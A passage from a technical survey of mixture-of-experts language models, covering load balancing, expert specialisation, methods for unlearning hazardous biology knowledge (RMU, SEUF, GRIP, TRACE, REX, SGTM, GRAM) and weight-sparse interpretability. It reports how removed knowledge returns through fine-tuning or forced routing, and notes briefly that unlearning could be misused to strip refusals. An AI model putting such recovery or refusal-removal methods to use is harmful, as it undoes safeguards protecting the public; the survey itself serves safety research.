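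EMO's training can also partly convert a finished model. Wang and colleagues took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more (about 5%) using document pools. With a quarter of its experts, the converted model scored 38.8 on MMLU, 3.5 points below its full score, compared with a loss of 1.4 points for EMO. The improvement from conversion is much larger than one would expect if routing were permanently fixed early in training.

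Unlearning, however, would mean removing experts, and EMO was tested by keeping them. The model still answers biology questions when the biology experts are kept, which shows that those experts are sufficient. For unlearning, they must also be necessary, so that the model fails without them. If the same facts were also stored in other experts, the model could still answer after the biology experts were removed. Every EMO subset also keeps the shared expert and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and these may hold part of the knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts for some users, or restrict access to biomedical ones, but they leave this to future work.

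### Rare subjects and spare experts

Even a global count penalises having one expert per subject when the subjects differ in size. In the four-subject example, the subjects were equally common. If biology instead makes up 70% of the batch and the other three subjects 10% each, with the same router probabilities for each document, expert 1 has a mean probability of 0.52 and the others have 0.16 each. The loss is then 4 × (0.7 × 0.52 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.16), or about 1.65.

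Hazardous knowledge has the opposite problem, because it is rare. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 6 of 384 routed experts process each token, an even load gives every expert about 1.6% of the tokens, so a topic that makes up 0.01% of the training text can't fill even one expert. Global balancing would allow all of the topic's tokens to go to the same few experts, but most of the tokens those experts process would have to come from other topics. The hazardous knowledge would probably be mixed with other knowledge rather than scattered across many experts. Deleting those few experts might remove it, but would also remove the other knowledge they hold.

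Having more experts than the data needs creates a further difficulty. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* includes an experiment on artificial data for which the right arrangement is known. Six linear rules generated the data, each for its own cluster of inputs, and the researchers fitted a model with 16 experts. They added a penalty for uneven use of the experts, calculated over all the data, and varied its coefficient from 0 to 1. The penalty's formula differs from the one above, but it also favours using the experts equally.

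The researchers measured the spread with an effective number of experts, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of use. It is 16 when sixteen experts are used equally and 1 when one expert does everything. Without the penalty, the effective number was 6.09 when the six clusters were equally common, so the model used about as many experts as there were rules. When the clusters were unequal, it was 3.82, against a true value of 3.79. The fit met the researchers' standard for accuracy in 100% of runs with equal clusters and 85% with unequal ones. At penalty coefficients of 0.4 or more, the share of runs that met it fell to between 25% and 45%.

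Pruning showed the same effect. The unpenalised models reached their best accuracy with about six experts, while the strongly balanced ones needed nearly all 16. The penalty had spread work that one expert could do across several.

Mild balancing was less harmful. At a coefficient of 0.1, the success rates didn't change, although the effective number of experts rose to about 7.0 for equal clusters and 5.4 for unequal ones. These coefficients aren't comparable with those for language models, so the experiment can't show whether the balancing in real models counts as mild. Linear rules and well-separated clusters are also far simpler than language. Still, the experiment clearly shows that balancing can spread knowledge over more experts than the task requires, even when the count covers all the data.

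Several methods are designed to make experts more distinct while keeping the load even. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) adds an orthogonality loss and a variance loss to the usual balancing loss, and examines how they affect the overlap between experts and the evenness of the load. If the two goals are compatible, developers needn't choose between specialised experts and keeping chips busy. But less overlap in general doesn't guarantee that a particular hazardous subject ends up in a few experts, or that each expert responds to one recognisable concept.

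Teng and colleagues address a different weakness. Experts that the router seldom prefers can be poorly trained for the tokens they do receive, so the method gives extra weight to routing outcomes with high losses. When the researchers deliberately sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the damage was 4.3% smaller than in a standard model. This improves reliability but might make unlearning by deletion less effective. If a developer deletes the best expert for a subject, the router picks the next one, which this method has made more capable. Teng and colleagues also found that experts became more specialised by domain, so the net effect could help or hinder unlearning.

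None of these studies trains models with different kinds or strengths of balancing and then measures unlearning, so their routing results don't show whether balancing makes unlearning harder. Qiu and colleagues' models would suit such a test well because they come in pairs that differ in little except the balancing. Balancing might affect even RMU, which doesn't target particular experts, because the representations RMU alters feed the routers in later layers and could change which experts they select.

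### How concentrated knowledge is in existing models

Other researchers have looked for knowledge in existing MoE models by switching parts off. Their results show how concentrated knowledge remains in a kind of model that developers normally train with balancing, but they can't show what balancing caused, because the researchers didn't vary it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on simple facts, such as a country's capital, in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*. For each kind of fact, they identified the experts the model used most and blocked the top 1, 5 or 10. They scored answers by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the model's first choice and 0.5 if it is always the second. The table gives some of their results for two models, Qwen 1.5-MoE and OLMoE.

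| Kind of fact | Qwen 1.5-MoE, all experts | Qwen 1.5-MoE, top 10 blocked | OLMoE, all experts | OLMoE, top 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's birthplace | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Country's capital | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Country's language | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Ten experts are about 1% of the routed experts in OLMoE and less than that in Qwen 1.5-MoE, so a drop from 0.71 to 0.40 indicates considerable concentration. But most of the facts survived in some form, and those about languages were barely affected in Qwen 1.5-MoE. The most fragile facts were capitals in Qwen 1.5-MoE and the colours of fruit in OLMoE. A developer couldn't assume that a deletion method that worked for one subject, or in one model, would work for another.

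The most important experts often served several kinds of fact. In Qwen 1.5-MoE, one expert in layer 20 was among the five most used for birthplaces, capitals and languages alike, so deleting it to remove one kind of fact could damage the others. Knowledge also depended on both routed and shared experts. The model had the right answer among its top ten guesses 3% of the time with only its shared experts working, and 0% with only the highest-scoring routed expert for each token. With both, the figure was 82%, close to the intact model's 85%.

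Knowledge looks more concentrated at the level of individual neurons than at the level of whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons inside the experts of six models. A neuron's score for a domain combines how strongly it responds to text from that domain, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how much the neuron can change the layer's output. Among the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two separate samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74%, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

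These neurons were concentrated in some of the experts. Depending on the model, the 10% of experts with the most of them held 42–74% of the neurons selected for a domain. But experts typically contained important neurons for several domains, which helps explain why researchers who look only at whole experts disagree about whether experts specialise. The balancing loss affects which tokens an expert receives, but it has no term for neurons. An expert that serves several domains can still use one group of neurons for mathematics and another for medicine.

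These data also provide weak evidence that balancing matters in released models. Wang and colleagues note that Qwen3 used global balancing, while OLMoE used micro-batches. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts in which each domain's neurons were over-represented, which made up 16% of all experts in Qwen3 and 17% in OLMoE. In Qwen3, these experts received 40% of the token assignments for their own domain and 14% for other domains. In OLMoE, the figures were 30% and 17%. Routing was therefore more domain-specific in Qwen3, as one would predict from global balancing, but the models also differ in size, data and number of experts.

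Zhou and colleagues then set a domain's top 10% of neurons to zero and tested the model on that domain. In all six models, scores on two coding tests fell to 0.4% or less, even where the intact model had scored above 90%, and scores on GSM8K fell to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the damage came from removing those particular neurons. Medicine was harder to remove. On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, scores fell by between 5 and 38 points in five models. The sixth model's score rose, but only because the intact model had answered "maybe" to almost everything and the damaged one stopped doing so.

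The medical result is probably the closest of these to hazardous biology, and it is the least encouraging. The collapse in coding is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because a model must write a whole program correctly to score at all, so general damage to its writing could bring the score to zero. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain they had removed, so they don't show whether a model without its coding neurons could still hold a conversation. There is reason to think its conversation would suffer, because 60–72% of the neurons in a domain's top 6.25% were also in the top set of at least one other domain.

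## Whether knowledge can be removed by taking out parts of a model

Most unlearning methods train an existing model until it fails on the forget set, rather than deleting the parts that hold the knowledge. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, this training can lower the score partly by sending the text to different experts, and so leave some of the knowledge in the experts that no longer process it.

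### How unlearning misses the right experts

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient ascent, on two MoE models and two dense ones. Gradient ascent trains the model to give lower probabilities to the text it should forget. The MoE models usually lost much more general ability than the dense ones. With RMU, Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 26.1%, close to guessing, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 35.6%.

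In the other MoE model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer processed most of the tokens in the WMDP forget text. Unlearning ought to change those experts, but as gradient ascent went on, the model used fewer and fewer of the experts it had originally used for this text.

To make the model worse at predicting the forget text, unlearning can change the weights of the experts that process that text, or change the router's scores so that other experts process it. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gradients for the router's weights than for the experts' and attributes this to a single small matrix controlling every expert in the layer. Training therefore lowers the original experts' scores, and some of the text goes to experts that know less about it, which makes predictions worse and so improves the forget loss. After that, the original experts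 barely change, because an expert gets no gradient from a token it doesn't process. Training instead damages the replacement experts, which other subjects depend on.

Freezing the router's weights doesn't prevent this, because a router calculates its scores from each token's representation, and unlearning changes the representations that come from earlier layers. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on text that the model should still handle well. They calculated each token's routing stability by dividing the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. If a token used eight experts before and eight after, with four in common, its routing stability is 4/12, or 0.33. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, RMU lowered the average to 0.43. With the router frozen, the average was still only 0.57.

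To test whether the abandoned experts still held the knowledge, Zhu and colleagues made the unlearned model use the experts that its original router would have chosen. Its accuracy on WMDP rose from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge had survived. But they count this as recovering only 11% of the forgotten questions, which suggests that the change in routing explains a small part of the fall in accuracy. Unlearning may have damaged the original experts before the router began sending the text to others, and it also changed other parts of the model.

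### Keeping the router steady

SEUF, the method that Zhuang and colleagues propose, tries to keep the forget text with one relevant expert while unlearning changes that expert. It first finds the expert to which the router gives the most weight, on average, over a sample of forget text. It then trains only that expert and its router, and adds an anchor loss for the layer:

‖g − a‖²

Here g lists the weights that the router gives to the layer's experts, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. If the chosen expert has a weight of 0.6 and one other expert has 0.4, the anchor loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the chosen expert's weight falls to 0.2 and the other's rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 1.28. The loss therefore penalizes the router for sending the text to other experts. On forget text, the anchor loss does roughly the opposite of a load-balancing loss.

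Qwen1.5-MoE scored 53.5% on MMLU with SEUF added to RMU, compared with 35.6% with RMU alone. Its WMDP score was 25.4%, and only 0.06% of its weights had changed. When Zhuang and colleagues picked the expert at random, the WMDP score stayed at 35.1%, so the choice of expert mattered. It mattered much less in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the WMDP score was 27.2% with a random expert and 28.6% with the chosen one. RMU corrupts representations, and it may be able to do this through an expert that holds little knowledge of the subject. Successful unlearning through one expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert held the knowledge.

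GRIP replaces the anchor loss with a limit on how the router can change. Let x be the representation of a token from the retain set, and Δw the change in the router's weights for one expert. If the token originally used that expert, GRIP requires Δw·x = 0, so the expert's score for the token stays the same. If the token didn't use the expert, the expert's score may rise, but not enough for the router to select it. For example, if the lowest-scoring selected expert has a score of 2.0 and this one has 1.5, its score must rise by less than 0.5. The experts' own weights can change freely, so unlearning can act on all the experts that process the forget text.

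Checking these conditions for the whole retain set would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues check them on small batches. This makes unlearning take 1.71 times as long. A faster version, which takes 1.21 times as long, lets unlearning run without limits and corrects the router once at the end. With RMU, the batch version raised routing stability from 0.43 to 0.96 and accuracy on retained knowledge from 35% to 65%, compared with 58% for SEUF. When they forced the model to use its original experts, WMDP accuracy rose from 24% to 27% with GRIP and from 25% to 33% with SEUF. This last comparison is the most informative about forgetting, because GRIP's limits apply to retained text and only indirectly keep the forget text with its original experts.

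Even with a steady router, unlearning can protect the wrong experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show this by writing out the gradient for one expert when training raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text:

−p_f g_f + λ p_r g_r

Here p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, g_f and g_r are the average gradients from those tokens, and λ sets the strength of protection. Suppose 30% of forget tokens use an expert but only 2% of retain tokens do. If λ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is 15 times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 15 would balance the two in that expert, but would make the protection 15 times as strong as the push to forget in any expert that both sets use equally.

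Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, trains only the experts that the forget text uses unusually often, and gives extra weight to the retain tokens that also use those experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE left MMLU at 58.2%, close to the original 59.5%, while SEUF left it at 49.2%. Average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP was near chance for both, at 27.1% for TRACE and 26.1% for SEUF. Training the selected experts without the extra weights already gave an MMLU of 57.3%, so most of the improvement over SEUF came from choosing the right experts.

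These results conflict on how many experts to change. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing one worked best. At a similar level of forgetting, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0% on MMLU with one expert changed, 46.5% with six changed in the same layer and 25.7% with six changed in different layers. GRIP and TRACE change many experts and preserve more ability, so the number of experts changed may matter less than what happens to the router and how well the retain text protects each expert.

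None of the three studies varies load balancing, so they can't show whether it made unlearning harder. Their results are also stronger on preserving general ability than on preventing relearning. SEUF and GRIP both withstood adversarial prompts, and GRIP also withstood forced routing. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so neither tests relearning.

### Deciding where knowledge goes during training

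A developer who controlled where a model stored a subject would not need to search for it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by controlling which weights each piece of text can update. Normally, the gradient from any text reaches all the weights that helped to process it. Without adding a term to the loss, gradient routing sets part of the gradient to zero depending on the text, so text about viruses might update only a reserved group of neurons. After training, the developer deletes that group.

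A developer who can label the unwanted text could leave it out of training, which is called data filtering. Gradient routing has an advantage when some of the labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-weight model on children's stories and tried to remove stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of those stories had labels, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering, but it did more damage to the rest of the model's performance.

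The proposed explanation is **absorption**. Training on the labelled stories creates useful features in the reserved neurons. These neurons are also active on unlabelled stories about forests and improve the predictions there. That leaves less error for training to correct, so the other neurons learn less about forests. A rival method that gave the two kinds of story separate experts, with only one active at a time, didn't show this effect. Its forest expert was never trained on the unlabelled stories, so the other expert had to learn to predict them.

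Cloud and colleagues also used a sparsity penalty in one of their experiments. They trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with the digits 0–4 in one half and 5–9 in the other. To encourage the halves to specialise, they penalised the sum of the 32 numbers' absolute values, the same kind of penalty that favoured the readable arrangement in the two-neuron example. A second network that saw only the half for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. So a penalty that usually serves efficiency can work alongside gradient routing.

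Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or **SGTM**. In each layer of a 254-million-weight dense model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They then trained the model on Wikipedia, treating three groups of articles differently:

- Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved parts.
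- A sample of the other articles went through the model with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The rest, some of which contained unlabelled biology, updated everything as usual.

SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero after training. A relearning test measured how many biology tokens each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, when trained on a mixture that was half biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million, while the SGTM model needed 92 million. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million. Matching this filtered model is about as good a result as one could hope for, because the filtered model has little biology to recover and must learn it from new text.

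SGTM weakened the model's general knowledge as much as losing 5–6% of the compute spent on it would have. This slight weakening may explain part of the model's resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a less fully trained one that had the same general loss and had seen no articles labelled as biology. The two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

To measure how much knowledge ended up outside the reserved parts, they trained 64-million-weight models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Across models from 8 to 64 million weights, less knowledge ended up outside the reserved parts in the larger ones.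 But all of these models are tiny by current standards and too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

### Several removable subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to larger models and several subjects. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small network for each restricted subject to every layer of a dense model. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. A developer can then switch modules on or off for different users, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations. GRAM resembles an MoE model, but labels rather than a learned router determine which modules are active during training, so there is no load to balance.

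Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the model's loss / the baseline's full training

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the text. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean the model has 60% of the baseline's virology knowledge, because much of the early progress on any subject comes from learning ordinary language.

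In a test on children's stories, GRAM and filtering both scored 0.99 on one topic they were meant to keep, while GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65 on a topic they were meant to remove. Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-weight models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results on kept and removed subjects, but filtering used five times as much compute as GRAM because it needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations tested. When half of the text had no label, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, a difference that absorption would explain.

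GRAM also stayed close to filtering as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell with size, while performance on general text stayed near the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge, which they can't learn from general text. The trend is encouraging, but they trained only one model per method at each size from 2 billion weights up. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on the virology text it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its training settings.

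Their relearning test was fairly mild, with about half a million tokens for each subject. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. When all the text had labels, the simpler method of training the model on general text and then adding a small adapter for each restricted subject did as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on together.

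### Moving knowledge into experts that can be removed

SGTM and GRAM have to be used from the start of training, so they are little help to a developer who already has a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., October 2026) describes a method for existing MoE models called **REX**, short for Relocating into Removable Experts. The paper's main example is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers. Each layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which process each token.

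REX starts by adding eight experts to every layer. To fill them, Jin and colleagues count how often the model uses each existing expert on hazardous text and on general text, then copy the eight with the largest difference. A copy of an expert that the model uses heavily on all text would hold little that was specific to the hazardous subject. They also scale down the originals, by half in the Qwen3.5 biology run. Without this, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

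The next stage trains on both kinds of text. Gradient masking lets hazardous text update only the new experts and the router, and general text only the original experts and the router. The new experts can't process general text at this stage, so the original experts have to process it without them. Attention and the shared experts stay fixed. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the researchers also kept the new experts fixed, so hazardous text trained only the router, and the new experts kept the knowledge they had when they were copied.

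Two further losses control the routing. The **mass loss** uses z, the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts:

- on hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)
- on general text: 1 × max(0, z − 0.02)

With the settings for Qwen3.5, the loss is zero once the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. On general text, the **rank loss** pushes the score of every new expert at least 0.1 below that of the lowest-scoring original expert selected for the token. This helps keep the new experts from being selected later, when nothing else blocks them from processing general text.

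The mass loss is designed to make the load uneven. The eight new experts make up 3% of the routed experts in a layer, so even use would give them 3% of the weight. If they instead received 75% of both the tokens and the router's probability on a batch of hazardous text, the standard load-balancing loss for that batch would be about 18.6, compared with 1 for an even load. This assumes that the new experts share their 75% equally and the other 256 experts share the rest equally. In the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, the new experts' share of the weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

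Before release, the developer deletes the new experts, a step the researchers call excision. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts, the shared experts and attention, so REX then applies RMU to the experts in a few early layers. The table shows percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for Qwen3.5 and two other open MoE models. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instruction data from which the researchers had removed the life-science parts.

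| Model and treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| REX, deleted and cleaned with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, cleaned, fine-tuned with new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, cleaned, fine-tuned without new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
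| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Moving knowledge into the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score only slightly, from 83.2% to 81.8%. Deleting those experts lowered it to 62.9%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model kept about 65% of its original above-chance score. The RMU clean-up then lowered the score to 32.4%.

Jin and colleagues also put the new experts back into the cleaned model, which raised its score by 48.4 points to 80.8%. They conclude that those experts hold the hazardous knowledge, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The clean-up changed experts in only three of the 40 layers, so the original experts in the other layers kept whatever biology knowledge they had. Before the clean-up, deleting the new experts had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Much of the 48.4-point gain may come from hazardous text bypassing the experts that RMU had altered.

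### Who does the fine-tuning

The difference between REX and RMU is largest after fine-tuning. With RMU alone, Qwen3.5's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost back to its original level, although the fine-tuning data contained no life science. With REX, it rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

However, the 42.8% result depends on the developer fine-tuning the model with the hazardous experts attached, then deleting them again. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to those experts, so deleting them removes most of what the model learns from it. Something like absorption may also help. If the attached experts already predict such text well, little error is left to retrain the original experts.

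Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The test closest to that person's situation is fine-tuning the model after excision and clean-up. Qwen3.5 then scored 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it scored before the clean-up, and Intern-S2 scored 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU clean-up but not the excision. But Gemma 4 reached 55.7%, well below its 70.2% before the clean-up.

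Excision still made a lasting difference. When the researchers applied the same RMU clean-up to the original Qwen3.5 without excision, fine-tuning brought it to 78.8%, about 16 points above the 63.0% reached with excision. But the fine-tuning used unrelated data, and someone who wanted the knowledge back could train on biology text, as in the SGTM test. Jin and colleagues also don't report the effect of fine-tuning the 42.8% model again without the hazardous experts, which might well raise it towards 63%.

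REX also removed legitimate knowledge. After fine-tuning and the final deletion, Qwen3.5 scored 78.7% on MMLU, compared with 82.0% for RMU alone. Most of the loss was in subjects close to the target. REX lowered the score from 86.9% to 72.8% on the ten biology and health subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.7% on all other subjects. That is a considerable loss for a public model that people will use for medicine.

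### Whether the routing losses matter

Deleting parts of a network might lower a score whatever the parts contain, so Jin and colleagues ran a control on Intern-S2. They kept the new experts and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer. Over five random choices, the biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the eight new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, while MMLU was about the same after either deletion. The drop in biology therefore depended on which experts were deleted. A stricter comparison would be to delete the eight original experts most specific to biology without any relocation, which would show how much the extra training adds.

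They also removed the routing losses from the method and measured Intern-S2 after excision, before any clean-up. The biology score was 70.2% without the losses and 64.3% with them. This is close to a direct test of whether uneven routing helps unlearning, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the losses' effect depended on the rest of the method. A version without the routing losses or the block on general text scored 68.4%, lower than the version without only the losses. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be partly chance.

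An ordinary load-balancing loss could work against REX in later training. Because hazardous text is rare, even a global count would push general text into the new experts, and general knowledge could then build up in experts that the developer plans to delete. To avoid this, the developer could leave the new experts out of the count. The chips that hold them would often be idle, but these experts are a small part of the model. EMO kept each document within a small pool of experts while balancing the load across documents, which suggests that experts can specialise while training stays efficient.

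However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning could be misused to remove safety behaviours. A model's refusals would also be easier to lose if they depended on a few experts.

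## Whether sparsity makes models easier to interpret

Jin and colleagues could use REX without knowing what any expert did, because they only had to count how often the model used each one on hazardous text. If people could tell what each part of a model does, they could also check what else a deletion would remove, or look for the parts that produced a deceptive answer. Sparse weights, sparse experts and sparse activations all seem to make parts easier to interpret. But the versions of weight and activation sparsity that researchers have built for interpretability need more compute than an ordinary model of the same quality. Expert sparsity saves compute, but experts tend to handle small linguistic tasks that don't match the subjects developers want to remove.

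### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero. A neuron with few connections can read from only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

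To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for each task's **circuit**, the smallest set of parts that can do the task. They found circuits by pruning, which here is a method of analysis and saves no memory. Every part gets an on/off switch, and an optimiser sets the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of parts left on. A part that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input.

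The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections between parts as those of a dense model with similar loss on ordinary text. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model needed those parts.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

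1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the circuit's parts kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

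Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.02 in 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is probably the study's best evidence that the circuits describe real computation, because it was about the complete model and not the pruned one.

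### Whether weight sparsity saves anything

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, even though only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The sparse models have to be much wider to reach the same ability, and training still calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros.

Sparse models also run inefficiently on current hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. Weights scattered at random don't form solid blocks, so they usually have to use the slower units. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights couldn't match the computing density of one designed for solid blocks, because it would need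 extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

Current chips support one regular pattern of weight sparsity, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. It can at most double the speed of the multiplication, and Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup. This pattern can leave half the weights nonzero, while the 16-fold result comes from much sparser models. That result is therefore little evidence that this pattern makes a model easier to interpret.

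In this form, then, weight sparsity sacrifices efficiency for interpretability. A forum post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a "terrible cost" and presents the need to train special models as a drawback that the researchers accept to get clean circuits. A year after the original study, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says it is difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses roughly a thousand times that many for each token.

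When Gao and colleagues scaled up their models by adding weights while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, both ability and interpretability improved. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

Using a sparse model to explain a dense one takes less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to extract circuits from trained dense models without training a sparse one. Dense models may also be easier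 to interpret than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a dense model's computation can be described about as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

### Whether the circuits are really there

Searching for the smallest circuit that does a task can find one that the model doesn't use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The advantage was clear on two pronoun tasks, but smaller and less consistent on a task about question marks.

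Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a boy and "when" after a phrase about a girl. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts. Pruning had assembled a new ability out of parts that the model used for other things.

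In another test, the model had to complete phrases like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of those phrases wrong because they relied on the second name.

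Drori set unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Drori thinks the second method may be more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 parts for simple pronoun matching. Drori's criticism applies to the pruning, not to weight-sparse training, and it doesn't invalidate the correct prediction about long lists. But it leaves open whether the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter search. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) explores this problem further by varying weight sparsity, one of the factors that might change a researcher's conclusions.

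In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided searching for a circuit by studying single weights. They set one non-zero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count.

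| Model | Rules that passed on the text they came from | Rules that held up reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

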